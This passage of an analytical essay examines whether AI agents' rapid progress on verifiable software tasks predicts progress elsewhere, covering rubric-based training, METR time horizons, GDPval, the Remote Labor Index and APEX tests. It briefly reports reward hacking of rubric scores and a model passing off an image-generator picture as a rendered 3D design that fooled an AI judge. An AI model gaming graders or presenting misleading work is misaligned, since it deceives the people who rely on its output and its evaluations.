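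Code is also abundant and public. Large software projects publish their complete history, so an AI developer can often find a bug report, the change that fixed the bug, and a test that fails before the change and passes afterwards. Together these form a ready-made training task. SWE-bench, the predecessor of SWE-Bench Pro, contains 2,294 problems taken from such histories. In most other work, the drafts and the reasons for changing them are confidential or were never recorded. SemiAnalysis' *rl environments and rl for science* reports that developers have to build most reinforcement learning tasks from scratch, which can take a lot of labour.

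Programmers are also expensive to employ, so a tool that saves some of their time can sell for a high price. Their median pay in the United States was about $133,000 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, compared with about $50,000 for all workers.

Finally, the people who build AI models write software themselves. They use their own product every day, can tell good output from bad, and benefit immediately when it improves. No AI company employs nurses on the same scale to test a nursing agent. Users also produce valuable data. SemiAnalysis notes that this data let Cursor and Windsurf, two makers of coding tools, train competitive models of their own without a large lab's resources.

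It is hard to say how much each advantage contributed, because coding has all four. Mathematics is a rough comparison. Its market is much smaller, but its results are also easy to check, and AI became very good at it too. Law has high pay and many public documents but few automatic checks, and agents came to it later. This suggests that easy checking matters more than pay, though two examples are too few to be sure.

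### What agent benchmarks cover

Researchers have also concentrated on work that is easy to check. Computing and mathematics was by far the largest category of tasks in the 43 agent benchmarks that *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* covers, but it accounts for only 7.6% of American employment.

Tests are also scarce for some kinds of work that are mostly digital. The study estimates that 88% of management work is digital, but management accounted for only 1.4% of benchmark tasks. Legal work is 70% digital and accounted for 0.3%. Architecture and engineering work is 71% digital and accounted for 0.7%. The benchmarks also focused on finding information and working with computers, and largely left out dealing with other people, which is part of nearly every job.

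The study attributes this pattern mostly to researchers' preference for tasks they can describe briefly and score automatically. It did not test that explanation, but the gap in management and law is too large to explain easily by a lack of digital work. A language model sorted the tasks into categories, and its choices matched human reviewers' choices about 90% of the time in a small sample.

The comparison dates from March 2026, and newer benchmarks such as *APEX-Accounting* cover more professional work. The shortage of public tests means that a steep rise in average benchmark scores could come mostly from progress in software. It doesn't prove that AI is bad at management or that companies aren't training for it.

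### How reinforcement learning depends on scores

Cheap checking matters for training as well as for testing. In the method that Liu and colleagues used, a model attempts the same task several times, and the training program turns each score into an advantage:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose two of eight attempts pass and get a score of 1, while the other six get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each pass has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The program then adjusts the weights to make outputs like those that passed more likely and outputs like those that failed less likely. If all eight fail, their scores are the same, so the program has no difference to learn from. This is why Surge AI began with imitation and gave credit for partly finished work.

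The method needs many scores. One pass through Surge AI's 363 tasks, with eight attempts each, produces 2,904 pieces of work. A program can check them all cheaply, but a specialist who needed an hour for each would have to work full time for almost a year and a half. The scores must also be reasonably accurate, because training makes the model more likely to repeat a mistake that passes the check.

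Most work has no program that can check whether an answer is correct. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, standard reinforcement learning with verifiable answers fails for the vast majority of real-world tasks for this reason. People who see verification as a lasting barrier expect AI to keep improving at code and mathematics but progress more slowly on strategy, design or original research. Others think developers can build good enough graders for those tasks too.

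### Rubrics and AI judges

The main alternative to an automatic check is a *rubric*, a list of specific things that a good answer should or should not contain. An AI judge decides whether each item applies, and a program adds up the result. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a common formula:

score = (weight of desired features present + weight of faults avoided) / total weight

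A rubric breaks a vague judgment about quality into questions that are much easier to answer. For example, a rubric for a legal memo might give 3 points for finding the clause on ending a contract, 2 for the correct notice period and 5 for not inventing a court case. A memo that finds the clause, gets the notice period wrong and invents no cases scores (3 + 0 + 5)/10, or 0.8.

But the score only approximates quality, so training can raise it without improving the work. By the same formula, a blank page scores 0.5 because it contains no invented case, the same score as a memo that finds the clause and the notice period but invents a case. *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026) instead subtracts points for faults and gives no credit for avoiding them, so a blank page would score zero. It used this scoring to train a model on 865 tasks from ten domains.

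AI judges are very cheap. In an experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), a model produced about 12,800 answers in training, and judging them all cost about $12, or a tenth of a cent each. Experts wrote the criteria but did not have to mark the answers. Judges can also handle more than text. *Agent-R$^2$* (2026) trained a small model to produce office files. It converted documents and slides into images, and spreadsheets into values and formulas, so that an AI judge could inspect them. A more thorough judge that could use tools to examine the files was too slow for training.

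Some results are promising. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights on only 1,000 to 3,000 examples. The model outperformed models trained by several other methods on both open-ended research tasks and multiple-choice tests of expert knowledge. The survey also describes a study in which training on expert-written rubrics improved models of very different sizes on agent benchmarks they had not been trained on.

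Other gains were small or uncertain. In *FinanceHarness* (2026), training with rubrics raised an agent's financial research score by only 0.4 points, though it used just 172 practice tasks and machine-generated criteria. In the *Autorubric* experiment, the average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825, then declined as training continued. A repeat comparison with a second judge pointed the same way but was inconclusive, so part of the improvement may have been a better fit to the first judge's preferences.

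Writing good rubrics also remains hard. *FinProBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial work, calls it a critical bottleneck and cites a 27% gap between rubrics written by language models and those written by experts. If experts must write every rubric, developers will probably cover large, well-paid professions first. SemiAnalysis reports that training has already spread from mathematics to healthcare and financial modelling.

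Published experiments mostly use small models, and the leading companies reveal little about their training, so this evidence may understate what those companies can do. It still shows that reinforcement learning can work where a program can't check the answer. Rubrics should work best where experts can say in advance what a good result contains, as with a contract review or an audit report. They are less suited to a business strategy whose value becomes clear only years later, or to research where nobody yet knows what a good answer looks like.

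### The "growing chasm"

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks". They expect AI to keep improving quickly, so their claim is about uneven progress, not a general slowdown.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimated in March 2026 that AI's time horizon on easily verified software tasks was somewhere between a month and several years of human work. One piece of evidence was a C compiler that Anthropic's Claude had written almost entirely by itself. The estimate is very broad, and Redwood Research expects the horizon at 90% reliability to be much shorter.

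The main evidence on open-ended work comes from a test of AI research. Forecasts that AI will speed up its own development depend on AI being able to do this work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and clearly rejected both. A second model with different scaffolding failed in much the same way.

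In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and finished with more than half of one of their budgets unspent. Their own automated reviews found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their papers instead of changing their approach.

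That last detail makes it less clear that verification is the obstacle. The agents had useful criticism but did not act on it well, so a better grader during the six days might not have helped much. A better grader could still help in training if it rewarded agents for abandoning a bad approach. The researchers disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or stuck with their early choices for too long. Better scaffolding might correct some of the problems.

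The study covers only two papers, and its reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped lead the study, are known for doubting forecasts of explosive AI progress, a possible bias that they openly discuss. Stronger models have come out since. More importantly, one round of testing can reveal a gap between the two kinds of work, but finding out whether it is growing would take repeated tests of both with successive models. The researchers plan to run such tests on open-ended work.

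Training on verifiable tasks could narrow the gap without new graders if it also improved work that is hard to check. Surge AI's result makes this more plausible, since planning and checking one's work are useful in almost every job. But its office tasks and software problems both had automatic checks, so the experiment shows transfer from one verifiable domain to another. Nobody has yet tested transfer as directly from bookkeeping to business strategy, or from software to management.

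## Whether progress runs at the same pace in every domain

The third step of the argument is that agents will *soon* reach human level in other domains, which is a claim about speed. The most widely used evidence is METR's time horizons, which have grown very fast in software. They help to estimate when agents will reach human level in law or design only if AI is improving at a similar rate in those fields and the length of a task is a good guide to how hard it is for AI there too.

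### Computing a time horizon

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks and times them, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They get roughly the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the length is two hours, the square root of one times four. When METR has no reliable attempt, it uses an estimate.

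An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve assumes that each time a task's length doubles, the odds of success (successes per failure) fall by the same factor. Suppose an agent completes 80% of half-hour tasks, which is odds of 4 to 1, and a third of four-hour tasks, which is odds of 1 to 2. The odds fall eightfold over three doublings, so each doubling halves them.

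| Time a person needs | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of success | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of success | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

The curve crosses 50% at two hours, so that is the agent's time horizon. Its horizon at 80% reliability is only half an hour. The general formula has the same S-shape as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with the logarithm of a task's length as its difficulty:

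chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where h is the time horizon, t is the length of the task and β is the slope, which is 0.69 in the example. With a steep slope, an agent does nearly all short tasks and hardly any long ones. With a slope close to zero, length makes almost no difference, and the point where the curve crosses 50% means very little.

An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of two-hour tasks overall, but it may always succeed at some and always fail at others, even if its success rate falls steeply as tasks get longer. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its performance therefore varied a good deal even among software tasks of similar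 length.

### A working week of software

METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026, in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main result: models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

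AI time horizons have grown faster than at least one person close to the work expected. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a 24-hour horizon, which was already above the long-run trend (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By early March, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

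Such wide intervals matter less for forecasting than they might seem to. The longest tasks are the hardest to time, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) had measured people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. This changed the horizons by as much as a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by no more than 10%. When horizons double every 3.6 months, an error of a factor of 2.3 shifts the date of any milestone by only about four months.

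Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people, and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer software tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the growth in time horizons since GPT-4, whose horizon was under four minutes, came from crossing this range. That doesn't explain all of the recent growth, because by METR's figures the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 that November, doubling about every 3.7 months on tasks longer than 30 minutes.

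The pace in software is real, but METR gives three reasons why even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. First, METR times people who are new to each task. An accountant who has kept the same company's books for ten years gets far more done in eight hours than a newcomer would, and an eight-hour horizon refers to the newcomer's work. Second, nearly all of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Third, the tasks are well specified and a program can score them, while most jobs involve other people and aims that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

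The November update included some messier work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models designed new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's researchers considered useful, and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR chose both tasks because it considered them relevant to automating AI research. A time horizon of a week therefore does not mean that models can do all the work of METR's own researchers.

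Figures from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with what OpenAI and Google have disclosed about AI's success on their own research work. At 80% reliability, the METR-style horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough, because Naam derived the METR-style figures from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Some real requests are also impossible to fulfil, and if more than a fifth were, no model could reach 80% at any task length. Still, METR's first and third reasons would lead us to expect a gap in this direction, and it appears in the domain where horizons are longest.

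### Gaps in level and gaps in growth rate

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) compared domains using existing scores on nine benchmarks and measurements or estimates of how long the tasks take people. In software, science questions and competition mathematics, the best models at the time had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when an agent had to work through a computer's screen or a web browser, but they grew at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about once every 20 months.

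Computer use was behind in level, while self-driving was behind in growth rate. The difference matters a great deal for forecasts. If two domains have the same doubling time, the lower one reaches any given horizon later by

delay = log₂(gap in level) × doubling time

A 40-fold gap is 5.3 doublings, and a 100-fold gap is 6.6. With a doubling time of four months, the delay is 21 to 27 months, which agrees with METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind.

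When domains grow at different rates, the delay between them is not constant. The table compares three hypothetical domains. The first resembles software in early 2025, the second starts 50 times lower but grows equally fast, and the third starts at the same level as software but doubles only every 20 months, the pace METR found for Tesla.

| | Starting horizon | Doubling time | Reaches 40 hours after | Reaches 2,000 hours after |
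|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 100 minutes | 4 months | 1.5 years | 3.4 years |
| Lower level | 2 minutes | 4 months | 3.4 years | 5.3 years |
| Slower growth | 100 minutes | 20 months | 7.6 years | 17 years |

The domain with the lower level reaches both a working week and a working year about two years after software. The domain with slower growth reaches a working week six years after software and a working year nearly fourteen years after, because each further doubling adds 16 months to the delay. Success in software is therefore a useful early warning for the first domain, but it becomes a worse guide to the second as software advances.

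METR's comparison found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential, which favours the extrapolation. But it can't show whether domains with very short horizons usually catch up, because screen-based computer use was the only one it included. If computer use and software improve at the same rate, computer use would reach software's early-2025 level in about early 2027, a prediction that people can check. Self-driving is a loose comparison, because METR had to use a different method for it, and a car that fails once an hour is a bigger problem than an agent that fails at an hour-long task.

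The choice of benchmarks probably also makes progress look more even than it is. Benchmark developers prefer work that is easy to score, and they tend to pick tasks that models can't yet do but may soon be able to. METR points out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that hardly appear in its data. Models can also start from a very low level, as they do on physical tasks. A researcher who worked on METR's original time-horizon paper put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes.

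In some domains, METR found that a horizon was not meaningful. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, but this only reflects that questions get little harder as videos get longer. On a set of freelance programming jobs, success was not significantly related to a job's price, which one would expect to rise with the hours required. METR excluded both cases as unsuitable for the method. Two larger studies of paid work have since found the same pattern, so it may be the usual one outside the kind of task METR uses.

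### Thousands of written tasks

The broader of the two is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the MIT FutureTech research group. The researchers took more than 6,000 work tasks from the O\*NET database and wrote one or two examples of each. Five of 41 language models answered each example. People with experience of the work then rated the answers from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see them, giving over 60,000 ratings. A score of 7 means a manager could use the answer without edits, 8 means it matches an average worker's, and 9 means it is better.

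Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7 and 50% scored at least 8. The second figure is closer to human level as defined here.

Success fell only slightly as tasks got longer. If models succeed on a task 60% of the time, making it ten times as long lowers the rate to about 53%. Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data and got a slope four times as steep, which would lower the rate to about 34%. They checked several possible explanations for the difference. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks hardly changed its slope, and errors in people's estimates of task length would have to be implausibly large to explain the gap.

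The researchers think the main reason for the difference may be that METR's tasks are more deterministic, with a particular bug to find or a known algorithm to write. The form of the task seems to matter, not just whether it involves software, because the slope within the study's own computer and mathematical occupations was almost as flat as in the whole sample. In a long programming project, a mistake at one step can ruin all the later ones and make a test fail, whereas a written answer with a weak paragraph may still be good enough for a manager.

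The "waves" and "tides" of the title are two ways progress could reach workers. Progress comes in waves if the curve is steep. Suppose a new model doubles the odds of success on every task. On a steep curve, most tasks have a success rate near 0% or 100%, where doubling the odds changes little. A 2% chance becomes 4%, and a 98% chance becomes 99%. Only a narrow band of tasks in the middle changes much, and this band moves to longer tasks as models improve. Workers whose tasks it reaches see AI go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding within a short time.

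On the flat curve, no group of tasks has a success rate near 0% or 100%. In the spring of 2024, the predicted success of the leading models ranged from 67% on six-minute tasks to 44% on five-day tasks. Doubling the odds of success would add between 13 and 17 percentage points at every task length in that range, so short and long tasks would improve together.

A flat curve alone would not show that progress is broad, because models could be improving in some occupations and not in others. Mertens and colleagues conclude that it is broad partly because newer models' curves were higher than older ones' by about the same amount at every task length, and because the gains were similar across most groups of occupations. On tasks of an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

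The levels were also fairly even, as these examples show.

| Group of occupations | Usable without edits | Average length of task |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours |
| Healthcare practitioners | 64.9% | 3.8 hours |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours |

Legal work had the lowest rate, and installation and repair had the highest. Computing, the usual starting point for the extrapolation, was below the average of 60%, so this test doesn't support the idea that software leads and other work follows. The results are good evidence that language models' ability to write useful answers extends well beyond software and is growing in many occupations together. This is consistent with shared causes, such as pretraining.

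That surprising order depends a lot on how Mertens and colleagues chose and set the tasks. GPT-4 first screened the O\*NET list, and the researchers kept only tasks where it estimated a language model would save at least 10% of the time. This removed purely physical work, so the 69% for installation and repair covers the written side of the job, not the repair itself. Selecting tasks that suit language models also makes occupations look more alike than they are.

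The format removed much of what makes real work hard. Every prompt contained all the information the model needed, and the models could not open files, use software or ask anyone a question. The researchers asked for no more than 700 words, but they doubt that this held the models back much because most answers were well below the limit. However, computing tasks took people 20 hours on average, and it is hard to see how a few hundred words could replace all that work. Some raters may have judged a good plan or summary as if it were the finished job, which would help explain why length mattered so little. The models also lacked a coding agent's main advantage, the ability to test its programs.

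The study also gives a doubling time, but it is misleading. The length of task that models complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than in METR's latest results. But the study's curve of success against task length is so flat that raising success from 60% to 66% makes that length ten times as long. On METR's steeper curve, the same increase would require raising success from 60% to about 82%. Mertens and colleagues recognise the problem and prefer to measure progress by the success rate itself. By that measure, progress is rapid but much less dramatic, with the share of failures halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

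They project that, if the trend continues, the leading models will complete most tasks of this kind by 2030 with a success rate of 88% to 97% at the minimally sufficient level, and 85% to 96% at the level of an average worker. They call this a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow. The projection extrapolates several years from about five quarters of data. It also reaches the upper end of the curve, where small differences in the curve's assumed shape matter most. But the data end in 2025 and the models answered without tools, so current agents may already do better than the trend implies on tasks where tools help.

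Even if the projection is right, it covers only written tasks that come with all the necessary information. At a 90% success rate, some of these tasks would still be unsuitable for automation. METR's researcher notes that tasks where errors are serious and hard to spot may need a rate of 98% or more.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index avoids several of these limits. It consists of real freelance commissions, such as 3D models, animations, floor plans and web apps. Human judges compare the agent's finished files with those of the professional who did the job. The professionals also recorded how long they took, so the data are well suited to a time-horizon analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* attempted this analysis for three models from 2026, but it failed because the models' success did not fall as projects got longer and,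 if anything, rose slightly.

The examples make it fairly clear that the models usually failed because of the kind of work, not the amount of it. Transcribing a piece of music or trying out a real-time video game may not take a professional long, but the models could not do either. They took minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would have taken a person hours. Overall success rates were between 6% and 16%, which left few successes to compare across project lengths, so a gentle decline in success on longer projects could have gone unnoticed. A decline as steep as the one METR found would have been much harder to miss.

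This curve is about as flat as the one from MIT FutureTech, but far lower. Models did moderately well across almost all the written tasks, but they failed at most of the freelance projects, whatever their length, and succeeded at a few. The Center for AI Safety interprets its result as jaggedness, while Mertens and colleagues interpret theirs as broad progress. Both can be right, because nearly every occupation involves writing a few hundred words, whereas producing a finished animation also requires an agent to see, hear and operate specialised software.

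Given the freelance result, we can't assume that a model that can handle a week of programming can also handle an afternoon of music transcription. Even a month-long software horizon would not change that unless the model could also identify the notes in a recording. But progress could be sudden. If length is not the obstacle, a developer who solved the note-recognition problem might make short and long transcription jobs possible at the same time, rather than extending the model's range gradually from minutes to hours. A steady trend in software would give little warning of when that will happen.

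## Results on tests that cover many occupations

MIT FutureTech's written tasks and the freelance projects both covered many kinds of work but gave very different results. How informative a test is therefore depends on what the tasks require, what tools the agents have and who judges the results, as well as on the range of occupations it covers.

### GDPval

GDPval, the OpenAI test that Kahn cited against Shumer, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US output. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, chose the occupations with the highest total pay in those sectors, leaving out any in which less than 60% of the work was digital. Professionals from these occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work and supplied a finished version of each. In one task, described by Brand and Burnham (2026) in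 *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must turn a price list into a quote that meets certain World Health Organization standards.

Other professionals in the same occupation then compare the unlabeled AI and human versions and choose the better one or call it a tie. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The published scores cover 220 of the tasks, five for each occupation.

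In the autumn of 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties. The graders therefore preferred this model's work to the experts' work in about 70% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie, whereas two equally good professionals would each win half.

Recent models are much stronger, but comparisons with people are harder to find. OpenAI's launch page for one of them, *GPT-6 Astra*, has no GDPval score. The company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, *GDPval-AA v2.1*, in which an AI judge compares models with one another. The top three models have ratings of 1866, 1857 and 1856. On the usual Elo scale, a ten-point lead means winning about 51% of the time, so these models are almost level. The ratings don't show how far the models are above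 or below professionals.

The averages also hide large differences between occupations. Patwardhan and colleagues found that the strongest models of 2025 were close to parity in government, retail and wholesale trade, while in some occupations every model did badly. When every developer's model fails, the cause is more likely to be the work itself or a training method they all use than one company's priorities. Each occupation's score is rough, though, because it is based on only five tasks.

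An average score also leaves out how bad the failures are. When other experts rated the GPT-5 entries that had lost, their most common verdict was acceptable but weaker than the human version. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and recommendations of fraud. In 23% of cases, the second expert thought the AI's version was better.

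Checking for such failures takes up much of the time that a model saves. Experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. If an expert redoes every task on which the model falls short, the expected time in minutes is

time = model's time + 109 + (1 − success rate) × 404

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and succeeded 39% of the time, so the total was 360 minutes, only 11% less than the expert would need alone. At a success rate of 74%, the total would be about 220 minutes. Even if the model always succeeded, the expert would spend nearly two hours reviewing its work, unless the employer trusted it enough to skip the review.

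### The Remote Labor Index

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* uses 240 paid projects from 358 freelancers on the website Upwork, selected from an initial 550. The projects come from 23 of the site's 64 categories. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. A majority of three judges decides whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's.

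Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between judges, compared with 71% among GDPval's experts. But judges will usually agree when nearly every project fails. Even two judges who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time.

| Date of score | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
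| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The first three scores come from the test's developers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, whose staff run the human grading. The developers changed the test conditions substantially over time. At launch, an agent could spend up to $30 on a project. The developers' own scaffolds also had a one-hour limit and little of the software the projects required.

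By July the Center for AI Safety was giving each agent up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a powerful graphics chip when the project needed one. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. The Center also added a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised its work until the second approved it or the budget ran out.

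These changes must account for some of the rise, but probably not most of it. Brand and Burnham learned from the developers that the longer time limit and extra software were already in place when Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4%. In July, three models tested under similar conditions, apart from the budget, scored from 6.3% (GPT-5.5) to 15.8% (Fable 5).

The November score of 41.3% comes from the model's developer, Anthropic. It appears in the results table of *Claude Fable 5.2*, and the launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), is dated 9 November. The same table lists 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1. It does not list the graders or the budget, and it refers readers to a separate technical document for the method. Fable 5.1 scored only slightly higher than the 15.8% that human judges had given Fable 5, so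 there is no obvious sign that the grading had become more lenient.

A score of 41.3% may also be closer to human level than it sounds. A second competent freelancer would score below 100% on this test, because some of their work would be worse than the original freelancer's. Without a score for a second freelancer, it is hard to say what automation rate would match human performance.

### What happened when an AI judged the work

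Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge. It opened and inspected both sets of files in real programs, then assessed whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers adjusted the judge's strictness until its pass rate for four older models matched the human judges' 3.3%, then used it to grade two newer models.

| | Human judges | AI judge |
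|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of 2.9 and Opus 4.8 by a factor of 2.3. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it was useful for comparing them but not for measuring how close any of them was to a professional.

The Center for AI Safety thinks the judge failed because judging requires the same skills as doing the work. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and produce a realistic picture of it. The picture looked good, but an image generator had made it. The 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and had no surface textures. Only a judge that opened the model and examined its geometry would have noticed this.

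The AI judge's error is a particular problem for forecasts because it grew as the models improved. From the older models to Opus 4.8, the automation rate rose by a factor of about six according to the AI judge, but only 2.5 according to human judgement. This is a good reason to distrust automatic scores for work that people judge by looking or listening. It does not discredit every automatic score, since checking specific facts against an expert's list is an easier task for an AI judge.

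### Why the tests disagreed in late 2025

In late 2025, GDPval suggested that AI was nearly as good as experienced professionals, while the Remote Labor Index suggested it could do almost no paid freelance work. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, a newsletter issue about the economics of AI, attributed the difference to specification and context. GDPval gave models detailed instructions for self-contained tasks, whereas clients' descriptions of freelance projects left out more information.

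GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut their instructions to 42% of the original length, removing details such as where in the files to find certain data. But the freelance briefs were not especially vague. Reviewers had checked that each one was complete, and Brand and Burnham describe both tests as providing all the relevant information. Neither test included the colleagues, company policies and unrelated files an agent would encounter in an office. That limits what we can learn about jobs from either score, but it can't explain much of the gap between them.

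Task length is unlikely to have been the main obstacle in the Remote Labor Index, because models' success on its freelance projects did not fall with length. Those projects did take people longer on average than GDPval's tasks (29 hours versus 7), and models did worse on GDPval's longer tasks.

The type of file probably mattered most. GDPval's tasks are largely research and writing, and they usually produce text, spreadsheets, slides or PDFs. Freelance clients wanted animations, 3D models, architectural drawings and music. In the first round of freelance results, Scale Labs found poor quality in 45.6% of the failed projects, including images that looked like a child's work. It found missing or unfinished files, such as videos that stopped early, in 35.7%, and technical faults, such as corrupt or empty files, in 17.6%. The few successes included logos, sound effects, data retrieval and written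 reports. Reports are close to what GDPval tests, so the results disagree less when the work is similar.

Differences in grading seem less important. People judged both tests by comparing the AI's work with a professional's, and ties counted in the AI's favour. Brand and Burnham point out, however, that little is known about how graders on either test were led to judge the work as a paying customer would, rather than by its appearance. The one-hour limit for some agents was a more obvious handicap, because half the freelance projects had taken a person more than 11 hours.

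The two results were compatible because AI was close to professionals at producing self-contained documents but far behind them at producing multimedia. Although each test covered dozens of fields, neither score would have reliably predicted AI's performance on the other kind of work.

### Banking, law, accounting and tax

Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to help train and test AI, runs the APEX family of tests. They cover fewer occupations than GDPval but put the agent in a messier setting. According to Brand and Burnham, APEX-Agents has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law that take an expert about two hours each. In one task, the agent must decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law. The file system holds documents about the breach, along with papers on another client and on privacy laws outside Europe.

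An AI judge grades the answers against a rubric. Professionals wrote the tasks and AI models helped make them harder, so the tasks may not be typical of the work.

In February 2026 the best score on APEX-Agents was 30%. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists 75.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Mercor has revised the test since then, so the two scores are not exactly comparable, but much of the increase is probably real. Claude Opus 5.5 has the best scores on two related tests, with 61.8% for accounting and 67.6% for software engineering. Each test has its own tasks and marking scheme, so the differences between these scores do not show that AI is better at law than at software.

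The marking scheme can greatly affect a score. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* includes 50 professional tax assignments with 1,789 files, in which the agent must study a client's records and notice problems the client may have missed. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes only 10.8% of its attempts. This isn't directly comparable with the 61.8% for accounting, because a tax attempt passes only if it earns at least 95% of the available marks, while the main accounting score gives partial credit.

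Suppose an assignment has 20 equally weighted requirements and a model has an 80% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Its average mark is 80%, but its chance of meeting at least 19 of the 20 is about 7% (0.8²⁰ + 20 × 0.8¹⁹ × 0.2). The same model could therefore score 80% or 7%, depending on whether a test reports the average mark or the share of assignments that meet at least 19 requirements.

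Agents' Last Exam covers 55 occupations, more than GDPval. OpenAI groups it with tests of computer use and reports scores of 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra, 55.5% for Claude Opus 5, 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 48.7% for Claude Fable 5. These scores are averages over all the occupations. They would support extrapolating from one kind of work to others only if the models did moderately well in every occupation, but a model could get a similar score by doing very well in half of them and failing in the rest.

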